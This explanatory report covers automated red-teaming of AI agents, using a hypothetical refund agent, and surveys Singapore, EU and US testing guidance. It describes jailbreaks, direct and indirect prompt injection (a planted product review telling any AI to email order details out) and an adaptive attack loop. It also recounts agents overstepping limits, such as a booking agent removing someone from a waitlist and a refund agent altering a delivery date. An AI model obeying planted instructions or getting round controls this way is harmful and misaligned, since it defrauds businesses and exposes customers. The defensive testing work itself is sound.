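# Automated red-teaming of AI agents before deployment, and its place in testing and assurance requirements

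## What automated red-teaming of an AI agent is

Automated red-teaming uses software to attack an AI system and find out how it fails. An AI agent is a language model that plans over several steps and acts through tools, for example to send email or issue refunds. The attacking software looks for inputs that make the agent misuse its tools or break its own rules. This software is usually another language model, which writes an input, observes what the agent does, and tries a different one. Developers run these tests before release so that they can fix the failures they find. They may also show the results to customers, auditors or regulators.

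The method comes from computer security, where a red team copies the thinking and techniques of real attackers instead of running routine checks (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026, *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*). Security testers had also long automated part of their work through fuzzing, which means feeding a program many odd inputs until something breaks. Early red-teaming of language models still relied on people to write the test cases (*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, 2026). In February 2022, Perez, Huang and colleagues had one model write questions, a large chatbot answer them, and a classifier pick out the offensive answers, which numbered in the tens of thousands (*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*). A year later, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker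 need not talk to the system, because instructions hidden on a web page could steer Bing's chatbot when it read the page. Automated attacks on agents with tools are more recent. In June 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) still described them as comparatively little studied, and in July OpenAI announced a model it had trained to carry out such attacks.

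### A refund agent and its parts

A hypothetical online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. To answer customers, the agent reads their emails, order notes (gift messages, delivery instructions and courier remarks) and product reviews. Outsiders can write in all three, so they are untrusted channels. The agent's four tools let it look up orders, issue refunds, send email and edit customer records. The shop allows refunds only within 30 days of delivery and only to the card used for payment. Refunds above $100 also need staff approval.

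There is no consensus on what counts as an agent, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the usual parts. The model is the central language model, which takes in text and produces the next step. The instructions are the standing text that the developer gives it, here the refund rules. Memory holds information from earlier conversations or stored documents. Planning is the model's ability to turn a request into a series of steps: find the order, check the delivery date, issue the refund, write to the customer. Tools carry out the steps, and protocols are the standard formats the agent uses to communicate with tools and other agents. The framework's May 2026 version added controls (access limits, automatic guardrails, human approvals) and logging to the list.

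A tester has to attack all of these parts together, because one part can limit or worsen the harm from a weakness in another. If the $100 refund limit is written only in the instructions, an attacker who persuades the model to ignore it can get a refund of any size. The same attack gets at most $100 at a time if the payment system blocks larger refunds until a person approves them.

An agent differs from a chatbot in how it runs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, acts on each output (by calling a function, for instance) and puts the result into the next prompt. A tricked chatbot produces bad text that a person still has to read and act on, whereas a tricked refund agent has already paid out the money. Some actions are easy to reverse, such as changing a customer's address, but the shop cannot call back an email. Errors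 also carry over into later work. If the agent writes a false entry into a customer's record on Monday, it reads that entry as fact on Thursday.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a similar real attack on an agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. The attacking model, GPT-Red, practised on a simulated copy of the agent and then attacked the live one. It achieved all three of its goals: it got the price of an expensive item cut to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and got another customer's order cancelled.

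For the refund agent, six goals cover most of what an attacker might want.

| Attacker's goal | Tools misused | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undue refund | Issue refunds | The agent pays for an order that is months too old |
| Diverted refund | Edit records, issue refunds | A genuine refund goes to the attacker's card |
| Leaked customer data | Look up orders, send email | A stranger receives another customer's address and order history |
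| Corrupted records | Edit records | The agent marks an unreturned item as returned |
| Fraudulent email | Send email | Customers get a link to a fake payment page from the shop's own address |
| Blocked service | None, or edit records | The agent stops handling honest customers' refunds |

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

An attacker can pursue any of these goals in more than one way. These methods are usually named according to who is attacking and whose instructions the model follows.

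In a jailbreak, a user gets the agent to do what its rules forbid. A customer whose 30-day refund period has ended might draw the agent into a role-play about a shop with no rules on refunds and get a real refund. Direct prompt injection also comes from the user, but it works by adding instructions that compete with the developer's. The customer's email might include a passage disguised as an update to the shop's rules, which the model might then apply. A single message can easily be both, and NIST classifies both as direct prompting attacks.

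In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content that an AI agent may read. For example, someone posts a kettle review with a hidden instruction telling any AI that reads the page to send order details to an outside address. When a customer later asks the agent whether the kettle is known to leak, the agent reads the reviews and follows the instruction. The customer has no part in the attack and sees nothing odd, and the order details it sends may well be theirs. NIST points out that in many such attacks the victim is the system's own user.

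Email can carry both direct and indirect attacks. A customer who emails to demand an undue refund is the agent's user, so the attack is direct. If an honest customer forwards a fraudster's message, the attack is indirect, even though the text arrives through the same inbox. A tester therefore has to record who wrote the text as well as which channel it came through.

Injection works because a language model receives the developer's rules, the customer's request and the kettle review as one stream of text, in which nothing reliably marks which words are orders and which are only material to read. NIST compares this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Greshake and colleagues similarly compare processing untrusted text, in a model connected to outside sources, to running a stranger's code. Nobody has found a complete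 fix. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports a growing view that developers can contain the weakness but are unlikely ever to remove it. Testers therefore measure how hard an agent is to break rather than whether it can be broken, since nearly all agents can be.

### The attack loop

Nearly every automated red-teaming system has the same three roles. The automated attacker writes the attacks, the target is the agent under test, and the judge decides whether an attack succeeded. The judge may be a program, a model or a person. For the refund agent one round goes like this:

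1. The tester fixes a scenario, which is one user task, one attacker goal and the place where the attack enters. Here a customer asks about a kettle, the goal is leaked customer data, and the attack enters through a product review.
2. The attacker writes a review.
3. The agent carries out the customer's task in a test copy of the shop that contains the planted review. Software records the trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's steps, tool calls and outputs.
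4. The judge examines the outcome. For this goal a short program may be enough, since it only has to check whether an email containing another customer's details went to the attacker's address.
5. If the attack failed, the attacker receives some account of what happened and writes a new version.
6. The loop ends when an attack works or the allowed number of attempts runs out.

The fifth step varies most between systems. In *SecPO* (2026), the judge both scores the target's response and gives feedback for the next attempt. Its scale distinguishes a target that spotted the manipulation from one that partly went along with it, so the attacker can build on a partial success. In Damianakis and Psounis's system, a benchmark's own checker reports whether the attack reached its goal, and a language model reads the transcript and suggests changes. The attacker first tries one attack of each of the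 132 kinds in a published catalogue, then reworks the ones that failed. It sees the user's request, the agent's tool calls, what the tools returned and the visible replies, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, its standing instructions or the model's internal numbers. An outside tester can therefore run a loop like this on an agent whose model belongs to another company.

Automated red-teaming differs from replaying a list of known attacks because the attacks are revised in response to how the target behaves. These are called adaptive attacks. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study of twelve defences against jailbreaks and injections. For most of them, the original tests used fixed lists of attacks and found attack success rates (the share of attempts that succeed) close to zero. Once the attackers adapted, the rate rose above 90% for most of the twelve.

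### What automation adds to human red-teaming

The most obvious benefit of automation is volume. In their simplest experiment, Perez and colleagues generated half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies. The human-written set they used for comparison had 2,598 questions. If a failure turns up once in every 10,000 questions of a given kind, half a million such questions would produce it about 50 times, while 2,598 would have about a one-in-four chance of producing it at all. Human testers do not choose questions at random, and a good one will target weak spots. But rare failures matter for an agent that will handle thousands of emails a week.

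Automated tests are also easy to repeat. Language models do not always give the same output for the same input, so an agent may resist a planted review nine times and obey it the tenth. IMDA therefore advises organisations to run tests many times. Automation also makes it easier to retest after a change. If the shop replaces the model or rewrites the refund rules, it can rerun all the scenarios that night instead of booking a team of specialists again. OpenAI cites the slowness of human exercises as a main reason for building its attacker.

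Automated red-teaming may have advantages beyond the number of attacks it can try. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave an automated search and human experts the same budget of queries to one model. The search found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities and the experts found 12. The study tested a single model, not a working agent with tools, so it is weak evidence of how the refund agent would fare.

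Automated attackers tend to overuse one successful attack. When Perez and colleagues trained their question-writer by rewarding it for drawing offensive replies from a chatbot, its success rate passed 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reports that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that do not work. Later designs try to correct this by also measuring how much of the attack space they have tried. In the 2022 experiments by Perez and colleagues, 36% of the human-written questions were themselves offensive, against 2.3% of those from the simplest automated method, which they took as a sign that manual and automated testing catch different failures. They presented their method as a complement to manual testing, not as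 an exhaustive search.

### Testing, evaluation, red-teaming and assurance

People use these terms loosely, and official bodies have not settled their meanings either. The technology industry group TechNet (2025) noted that NIST had acknowledged inconsistent use of "red teaming" in a draft outline for a testing standard. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August 2026, still invited comments on what testing, evaluation, verification and validation mean. The distinctions below are workable, but readers of a supplier's test report should check which definitions it uses.

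Testing means running the agent on chosen inputs and recording what it does. The shop might send it several hundred ordinary refund requests and count the wrong decisions. Evaluation comes next and means judging whether that many wrong decisions is acceptable for this shop and these sums of money.

Red-teaming is testing in which the inputs come from an adversary. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) defines it as the search for test inputs that cause a model to fail. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines, distinguishes red-teaming, which looks for blind spots, from benchmarking, which measures an application against known reference points. Because the attacker is looking for failures, its success rate is not an estimate of how often ordinary customers will have problems. If the attacker breaks the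 refund agent in nine scenarios out of twenty, the shop has found nine scenarios to fix, but it can't conclude that 45% of its emails will end in fraud.

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence that others can examine, that a system meets stated requirements. It needs a requirement (such as "no text in a product review can cause a refund"), tests that bear on that requirement, and records good enough for someone outside the team to question. Red-teaming can supply part of the evidence, and IMDA warns in its guidelines that assurance claims lack credibility without well-designed tests. One successful attack through a review proves that the shop does not meet its requirement, but a thousand failed attempts show only that this attacker, with this budget, did not get through. NIST cautions that evaluations can underestimate what people with more time, more resources or better luck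 would find, and that the findings describe a system at one moment, before new attack techniques or changes to the model.

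## What Singapore asks organisations to test before they deploy an agent

If the refund shop operated in Singapore, it would find most of what it is asked to test in three documents from IMDA: a governance framework for AI agents and two testing guides called Starter Kits. All three are guidance. Compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Other agencies add advice on security, and banks and insurers must also satisfy their own regulator.

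### The framework for agents

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the first framework in the world to give businesses a comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly. The framework covers every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, including those that buy them. If the shop bought its agent, IMDA would advise it to settle responsibility for security and data protection in the contract, and to check that the product logs tool calls. Testers need those logs to establish what the agent did during an attack.

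IMDA says organisations should test agents for safety and security before deployment, to gain confidence that the agents work as expected and that the controls on them are effective. The usual methods for testing software and language models still apply, but IMDA asks organisations to adapt them in six ways.

One of IMDA's recommendations is to test for new risks, since an agent can take an unsafe action as well as give a wrong answer. IMDA suggests checking four things. Task execution is whether the agent completes its task accurately. Policy compliance is whether it follows set procedures and asks for human approval when it should, so a member of staff has to approve a $150 refund. Tool calling is whether it calls the right tools, with the right permissions and inputs, in the right order, so the refund agent should look up the delivery date before it pays. Robustness is how the agent responds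 to errors and edge cases, such as an order that arrived in two parcels three weeks apart.

IMDA also wants tests to cover the whole workflow, including the agent's reasoning and its tool calls, because a good final output can hide a fault. The refund agent might open three strangers' orders before sending a customer a polite, correct reply. When several agents work together, organisations should test each one alone and then the group, which may behave in ways that no single agent does. For instance, agents may compete, or one compromised agent may affect the rest. The shop has only one agent for now. If it added another to manage stock, a false note that a kettle had come back could lead the second agent to sell a kettle that the warehouse doesn't have.

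The test environment should mirror the live system as closely as possible, with tools and outside connections that behave as they do in use. IMDA weighs this against the danger of giving an untested agent tools that affect the real world. A sensible compromise for the shop is a copy of the payment system that accepts and records refunds but moves no money.

IMDA advises running tests many times, with varied data and small changes to the inputs, because serious misbehaviour may be rare. If an agent obeys the instructions in a particular planted review once in every 50 runs on average, a single run has a 2% chance of catching the problem, while 150 runs have about a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

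IMDA's last point is that all this testing produces more records than people can read. It suggests using a program to check structured tool calls, such as whether a refund went to the original card, and a language model or a person to assess the agent's free-form reasoning. The run as a whole still needs review, because a pattern may only show across several steps. IMDA notes that the industry now uses language models and agents to evaluate other agents, but it doesn't say how an organisation should check that those evaluators are right.

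### Whether the framework calls for red-teaming

The section on testing before deployment in IMDA's January framework does not mention red-teaming or adversarial testing. Red-teaming appears earlier, in a sample division of work between teams, where IMDA assigns pre-deployment testing to product teams and lists "regular red teaming and threat modelling" among the duties of cybersecurity teams. It does not tie the red-teaming to the release of an agent. The AI Verify Foundation, an IMDA subsidiary that sets AI standards with the private sector, describes the May 2026 update in its *Resource Library* as adding real-world case studies, and mentions no new tests.

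The section on testing is best read as calling for simulated attacks as well as simulated honest customers, although its literal wording would let the shop use only the honest ones. IMDA lists prompt injection among the risks that agents inherit from language models, and says that contact with outside systems makes an agent more vulnerable to it. It also expects tests to show that controls are effective. An instruction to ignore any commands found in product reviews is a control, and the shop can find out whether it works only by putting commands in a review.

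IMDA's advice on risk also helps a tester decide where to start. It lists factors that raise the impact of a failure, including a low tolerance for error, access to sensitive data, the power to change records and actions that are hard to reverse. Greater autonomy, more complex tasks and exposure to outside systems make a failure more likely. The refund agent has most of these risk factors because it handles money and personal data, edits records, sends emails that cannot be unsent, and constantly reads text from strangers.

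IMDA's framework also suggests requiring human approval before irreversible actions, such as making payments and sending communications. The shop requires it only for refunds above $100, so nobody checks emails or smaller refunds before they go out. A good part of the attacker's budget should go to those two routes.

IMDA expects some risk to remain even after an organisation has applied its safeguards. It leaves each organisation to decide whether this residual risk is tolerable, and sets no attack success rate above which an agent must not be deployed.

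### Security guidance from other agencies

For security details, IMDA refers organisations to two other government bodies. One is the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), whose *Draft Addendum on Securing Agentic AI* IMDA recommends for threat modelling, which means working out the specific steps an attacker could take to compromise a system. Common threats to agents include memory poisoning (planting false information in what the agent stores), tool misuse, and privilege compromise (using permissions the attacker should not have).

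IMDA also refers readers to the addendum for taint tracing, which maps every workflow to show how untrusted data can move through the system. In the shop, a gift message typed at the checkout becomes an order note. The lookup tool passes that note to the model, which can then send an email. Each such path from a stranger's input to the shop's outgoing email gives the red team a scenario to test. The addendum was still a draft for public consultation when IMDA cited it in January 2026, so it imposed no duties.

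The other document is the *Agentic Risk and Capability Framework* from the Government Technology Agency (GovTech). IMDA cites it, along with CSA's addendum, for a fuller list of controls than its own. IMDA's own sample controls include making tools accept only strictly formatted inputs, giving the agent only the tools it needs, and preventing it from writing to sensitive databases unless the task strictly requires it. The refund agent can edit customer records, so the shop should ask how much of that access the agent needs. If only staff could change payment details, an attacker would lose the easiest way to divert a refund. A red-team run could then test whether the system rejects the agent's attempt to change them, even when the model fully follows the attacker's instructions.

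IMDA offers both documents as further reading. They are still useful to testers because the framework's section on testing is about two pages long and describes no attacks.

### The Starter Kit for language-model applications

The first Starter Kit, which IMDA published in January 2026, is for applications that use large language models to produce text, such as question-answering and summarising systems. An agent that pays out money does more than produce text, but IMDA refers organisations to the kit for the basics of testing. Its intended readers include developers, outside testers and compliance staff. IMDA based the kit on practitioners' experience, including real-world tests by more than 30 companies in its Global AI Assurance Pilot.

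The kit covers five risks:

- Hallucination and inaccuracy: the application makes things up, for example a 60-day refund period.
- Bias in decision making: it treats some groups of people or organisations systematically worse than others.
- Undesirable content: it produces text that is socially harmful, illegal or against the organisation's policy.
- Data leakage: it reveals sensitive information.
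- Vulnerability to adversarial prompts: it produces unsafe output when someone attacks it with text designed to override its safety mechanisms.

The last of these risks is the best suited to red-teaming, followed closely by data leakage. IMDA recommends two levels of testing for each risk. Output testing checks how the finished application behaves from the outside, with all its safeguards in place. Component testing examines its internal parts, particularly when the outputs are disappointing. For adversarial prompts, output testing measures resistance to direct and indirect injections separately. Component testing then examines the input and output filters and the system prompt.

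Suppose a planted review gets the refund agent to email out a stranger's address. Component testing might show that the input filter checked the review and passed it as harmless, or that the filter is applied only to customers' emails. The output is the same in both cases, but in the first the shop needs a better filter and in the second it needs to run reviews through the one it has.

IMDA also lists public benchmarks (ready-made test sets) for adversarial prompts. As of January 2026, these were a jailbreak benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons was still developing, and test sets from Meta, Microsoft and the security firm Lakera. Microsoft's set, BIPIA, is the one listed for indirect injection. IMDA warns that the other three may not work as plug-and-play tests and suggests using them as references for attack techniques and goals. The same caution should apply to BIPIA, since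 no public test set will contain an attempt to divert a refund under this shop's rules. Similarly, IMDA recommends no core benchmark for data leakage because the sensitive data differ between applications.

Unlike the framework's section on testing, the kit discusses red-teaming by name. It has a chapter on what makes red-teaming good, with a separate part on automated red-teaming. Among other uses, IMDA suggests red-teaming to further test weaknesses that benchmarks have revealed. The shop could therefore run BIPIA first, then give its automated attacker more attempts in the channels where the agent did worst.

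### How much testing, and what score is enough

IMDA says neither question has a straightforward answer. Its procedure is to identify the relevant risks, run the tests, and assess the results. In the first step, the organisation decides how much to test and sets its thresholds, or passing marks. An application reaches what IMDA calls baseline safety and reliability when its results meet those thresholds. There is no universal baseline, because a medical diagnosis system needs to be more accurate than one that answers general customer enquiries.

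This leaves the organisation to set its own tests and judge the results. Fixing the thresholds before testing at least makes it harder to lower them after a bad result. For the refund agent, a usable threshold would state the attacker's effort as well as the score, because an agent can't clearly fail a requirement as vague as "resists prompt injection". For example, the threshold could be no refunds caused by text in a review in 500 attempts by a specified attacker.

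The kit also guards against misleadingly high scores. For data leakage and undesirable content, IMDA recommends testing helpfulness too, to see whether the application has become overcautious. An agent that refuses every request would block legitimate refunds along with fraudulent ones. IMDA does not list a helpfulness test under adversarial prompts, but the shop should add one, since blocked service is one of its six attacker goals.

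### Project Moonshot

Project Moonshot is the AI Verify Foundation's open-source toolkit for running such tests. IMDA planned to add the Starter Kit's recommended methods to Moonshot in stages, so that developers would not have to build each test themselves. The foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains how to use Moonshot with an earlier version of the kit, which covered four risks. The user selects the application, enters its access key, and chooses a test, such as one for data disclosure.

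This is a start for the refund agent. In January 2026 Moonshot already included Meta's prompt-injection tests. But the shop is most exposed to indirect injection, and IMDA listed the most relevant benchmark, BIPIA, as available on the code-sharing site GitHub, so the shop would have had to get it separately. To check whether money had moved under any benchmark, it would also need its own test copy of the shop, where it could plant reviews and inspect a payment record.

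### The Starter Kit for agents

IMDA launched a second kit, the *Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability*, on 14 October 2026. It extends the first kit and builds on the January framework, according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026). IMDA consulted government agencies, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. It plans to update the kit as practices improve. Like the first kit, the new one is a guide for organisations, and its launch created no duty to test.

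AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists four steps: identifying risks, designing tests, analysing the results and the agent's logs, and setting up continuous monitoring and retesting. The first kit included monitoring as part of its final step. The new list makes monitoring a separate step and adds logs to the analysis.

In the refund shop, the first step might be to identify a refund to the wrong card as a serious risk. The second would be to produce a test in which a gift message is written to cause that refund. In the third, the tester would check the logs to see whether the agent edited the card number, tried to and was blocked, or ignored the message. The fourth would be to repeat the test after each change to the agent and watch for similar edits in live use.

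The kit focuses mainly on how an agent reaches its result. Chee reports that it covers the tools the agent used, the information it accessed, the decisions it made, any erroneous or unauthorised actions, whether it respected its permissions and limits, and whether the safeguards worked. Most of these checks need a full trajectory, which an automated red-team run already records. Neither news report mentions red-teaming as part of the kit, although a safeguard against attackers is hard to validate without it.

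At the launch, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, cited incidents that suggest why the kit has to cover more than red-teaming. An experimental OpenAI agent gained access to non-public information in an Australian government system. Another agent, asked to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waitlist. Meta's Muse agent gave a buyer the home address of a Facebook Marketplace seller and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge.

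As far as the reports show, none of these agents was following an attacker's instructions. The gym agent was trying to do what its user wanted. If an honest but insistent customer asked for a late refund and the payment system refused it, the refund agent could fail in the same way by changing the delivery date to get the refund through. An automated attacker told to plant malicious reviews would not find that failure. The shop needs to test the agent on ordinary tasks with obstacles and check what it does to get round them.

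The guidance is likely to change again. A week before the launch, Tan Kiat How, senior minister of state for digital development and information, told Parliament that the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks to account for increasingly autonomous agents. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) also reported that the government was running trials to learn how to use such agents. On 4 November, Jasmin Lau, who holds the same post, said Singapore was developing safeguards and standards for agents with industry, regulators and international partners, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026).

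### Financial firms

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has gone further towards setting firm expectations. In November 2025 it proposed *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* for all financial institutions. Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) explains that they set out what MAS expects of firms' oversight, risk management systems, staff capabilities and controls over the life cycle of an AI system. Testing an agent before release would fit best under the life cycle controls. Firms would have a 12-month transition period once MAS issued the Guidelines, according to *Singapore*, a summary of the proposal by the law firm Linklaters.

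A firm has more reason to follow a supervisor's expectations than a voluntary kit, because the body that sets the expectations also supervises the firm. The proposal would not cover the refund shop, which is not a financial institution, but it would cover a bank that used a similar agent to handle disputed card payments.

MAS followed the proposal in March 2026 with a toolkit developed by a group of financial institutions and industry partners. It includes a handbook on putting AI risk management into practice, and Rahmat Lim's *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) notes that it extends to agentic AI. A bank's red team could use the handbook to see where its results fit in the bank's wider risk process.

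### From requests to evidence

Of the tests Singapore asks for, automated red-teaming is best suited to checking whether an agent resists attack and whether its safeguards hold. It reveals little about how accurately the agent does ordinary work.

The run can test only part of human approval. It can show whether a $150 refund reaches the approval step when an attacker tries to avoid it, but not whether a tired employee will read the request properly. IMDA warns of alert fatigue and of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before, and recommends regular audits of human oversight.

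Similarly, test attacks can set off the shop's monitoring alerts, but only live use will show whether anyone responds to them. In the table below, "framework" means IMDA's framework for agents, "LLM kit" means the January Starter Kit, and "agent kit" means the October Starter Kit.

| Request | Asked in | What a red-team run can supply | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace untrusted data and model threats | Framework | Which mapped paths an attacker can actually use | Paths that the map left out |
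| Complete tasks accurately | Framework | Whether the agent still finishes the customer's task under attack | Accuracy on ordinary refund requests |
| Follow policy and seek human approval | Framework | Refunds above $100 that an attack got past the approval step | Whether staff judge the requests well |
| Use tools correctly and within permissions | Framework, agent kit | Tool calls that an attack caused, with their inputs | Mistaken calls in normal work |
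| Cope with errors and edge cases | Framework | Responses to hostile or misleading text | Responses to ordinary faults, such as a payment outage |
| Test agents together | Framework | How far a compromise spreads, if the test includes every agent | Poor coordination between uncompromised agents |
| Test repeatedly on varied data | Framework | Attempts and successes for each scenario | How often ordinary customers will meet a failure |
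| Resist adversarial prompts | LLM kit | Success rates for direct and indirect injection | Proof that no attack works |
| Prevent data leakage | LLM kit | Customer details that the attacker obtained | Accidental leaks with no attacker |
| Avoid undesirable content | LLM kit | How easily an attacker can draw it out | How often it appears in ordinary use |
| Avoid hallucination and bias | LLM kit | Very little | Error rates and comparisons between groups of customers |
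| Check that safeguards work | Framework, agent kit | Which safeguards stopped an attack and which failed | The strength of safeguards that no attack reached |
| Monitor and retest after release | All three | Whether alerts went off during test attacks, and scenarios to rerun | What the live agent does, and whether staff respond |

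## What the EU, the US, the UK and international standards require

If the refund shop also sold to customers in Europe and the US, it would face a mix of laws and voluntary guidance. As of December 2026, an EU law in force requires companies that make the most powerful AI models to do adversarial testing. This duty does not extend to a shop that builds an agent on one of those models.

The shop does have a more general duty to test. Its agent reads names, addresses and order histories, so data protection law applies. Article 32 of both the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the UK's version requires security that suits the risk, including, where appropriate, regular testing of whether the safeguards work. The article does not mention AI or red-teaming. But if a planted review got the agent to email order histories to a stranger, a shop that had never tested for such an attack would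 find it hard to defend its security.

### The EU's rule for the most powerful models

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". General-purpose models can do many different tasks and go into many different products. They pose systemic risk if their capabilities could cause harm on a large scale across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that break the rules up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

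Article 55 does not specify how many attacks to try or who should try them. *Recital 114*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, adds that providers should evaluate a model, particularly before first releasing it, and that the testing may be internal or independent, as appropriate.

Most of the detail comes from a voluntary code that independent experts drafted. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Article 55 still binds providers that don't sign, and they have to show by other means that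 they comply.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists red-teaming as one possible evaluation method, alongside benchmarks and simulations. Signatories must also do some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so they cannot rely only on a fixed set of questions.

The chapter also requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. They must test the model in conditions that match its expected use, including access to similar tools. If a provider knows that its customers will connect the model to email and payment systems, testing it only as a chatbot would not be enough.

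A provider that relies on a safeguard to justify a release must test that safeguard under attack, and test it harder the more the decision depends on it. For example, a company that considers its model safe to release only because a filter blocks questions about biological weapons needs to try hard to get past that filter.

Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or the provider looked early for evaluators and could not find any. In the second case, the provider must allow for the extra uncertainty. Evaluators need adequate access, computing power and time, and Samwald and colleagues suggest that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The provider reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must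 include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so a regulator can read some of the actual attacks and replies rather than only a success rate.

The code requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. A provider could test all four thoroughly without checking whether a gift message can cause the shop's refund to go to the wrong card.

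### The EU's rule for high-risk systems

The AI Act also has rules for whole systems, which would cover an agent together with its tools. They apply only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as recruitment, credit scoring and safety components in certain products. Handling customer refunds is not on the list, but the shop's agent would probably become high-risk if it decided which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments.

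*Article 15*, in the text on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. It lists several kinds of attack, including poisoning training data and designing inputs to cause errors. It does not mention prompt injection, but a planted note that persuaded the agent to approve a loan would be such an attempt. It does not mention red-teaming either, but a provider would struggle to show that a system resists attacks without testing it against them.

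Article 9 of the Act comes closer to setting a pass mark. Before release, providers must test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined in advance. The instalment agent's provider would therefore have to choose a threshold, such as the highest acceptable rate of fraudulent approvals under a given attack. Article 15 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but doesn't require the same for its resistance to attack.

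These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

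The Omnibus also confirms that a high-risk system can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it satisfies the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. A company that sells agents might then do one set of security tests for both laws.

### Who tests what when the model belongs to someone else

Most companies that build agents use a model made by another company, and the model's maker keeps the Article 55 duties. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that under the Commission's guidelines the maker stays responsible for the model even when another company builds it into a product, unless the maker has explicitly excluded the EU market.

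The shop could become the provider of a model by modifying an existing one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Training a large model further on a few thousand old refund emails would use a tiny fraction of that.

The duties for a high-risk system fall on its provider, which is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it into use under their own name. The shop would be the provider of the instalment agent. If the shop had bought a finished agent for approving credit, the seller would be the provider, and the shop would mainly have to follow the instructions and monitor the agent's use. If the shop bought an ordinary customer-service agent and turned it into one that approves credit, the shop would become the provider.

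Someone testing an agent built on a rented model may need access that only the model's maker can give. Under the Digital Omnibus, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including the supplier of the model, must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. If a customer changes an agent in a way that makes it high-risk, the company that sold it must also help that customer, including with access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. Breaking either rule can lead to a fine. Both rules take effect with the other high-risk duties, and until then testers can rely only on the access they negotiate.

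The AI Act's high-risk rules will never apply to an ordinary refund agent, because they don't cover refunds. The model's maker tests for systemic risks, but no part of the Act requires anyone to check whether a kettle review can make the agent send an email containing another customer's address.

### The United States

The US has no general federal law that makes companies red-team their models or agents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report red-team results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

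Most of what remains at federal level is voluntary guidance from NIST. Its *Generative AI Profile* (2024) suggests red-teaming systems to assess their resistance to prompt injection, data poisoning and other attacks. The profile is more specific than Article 15 but not binding, and it applies to a refund agent as well as to a large model.

NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It tests models from leading developers under voluntary agreements. In January 2025 it published an experiment on agent hijacking (its term for indirect prompt injection) that used an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack from an existing public benchmark succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack that a red team designed for that model succeeded 81% of the time.

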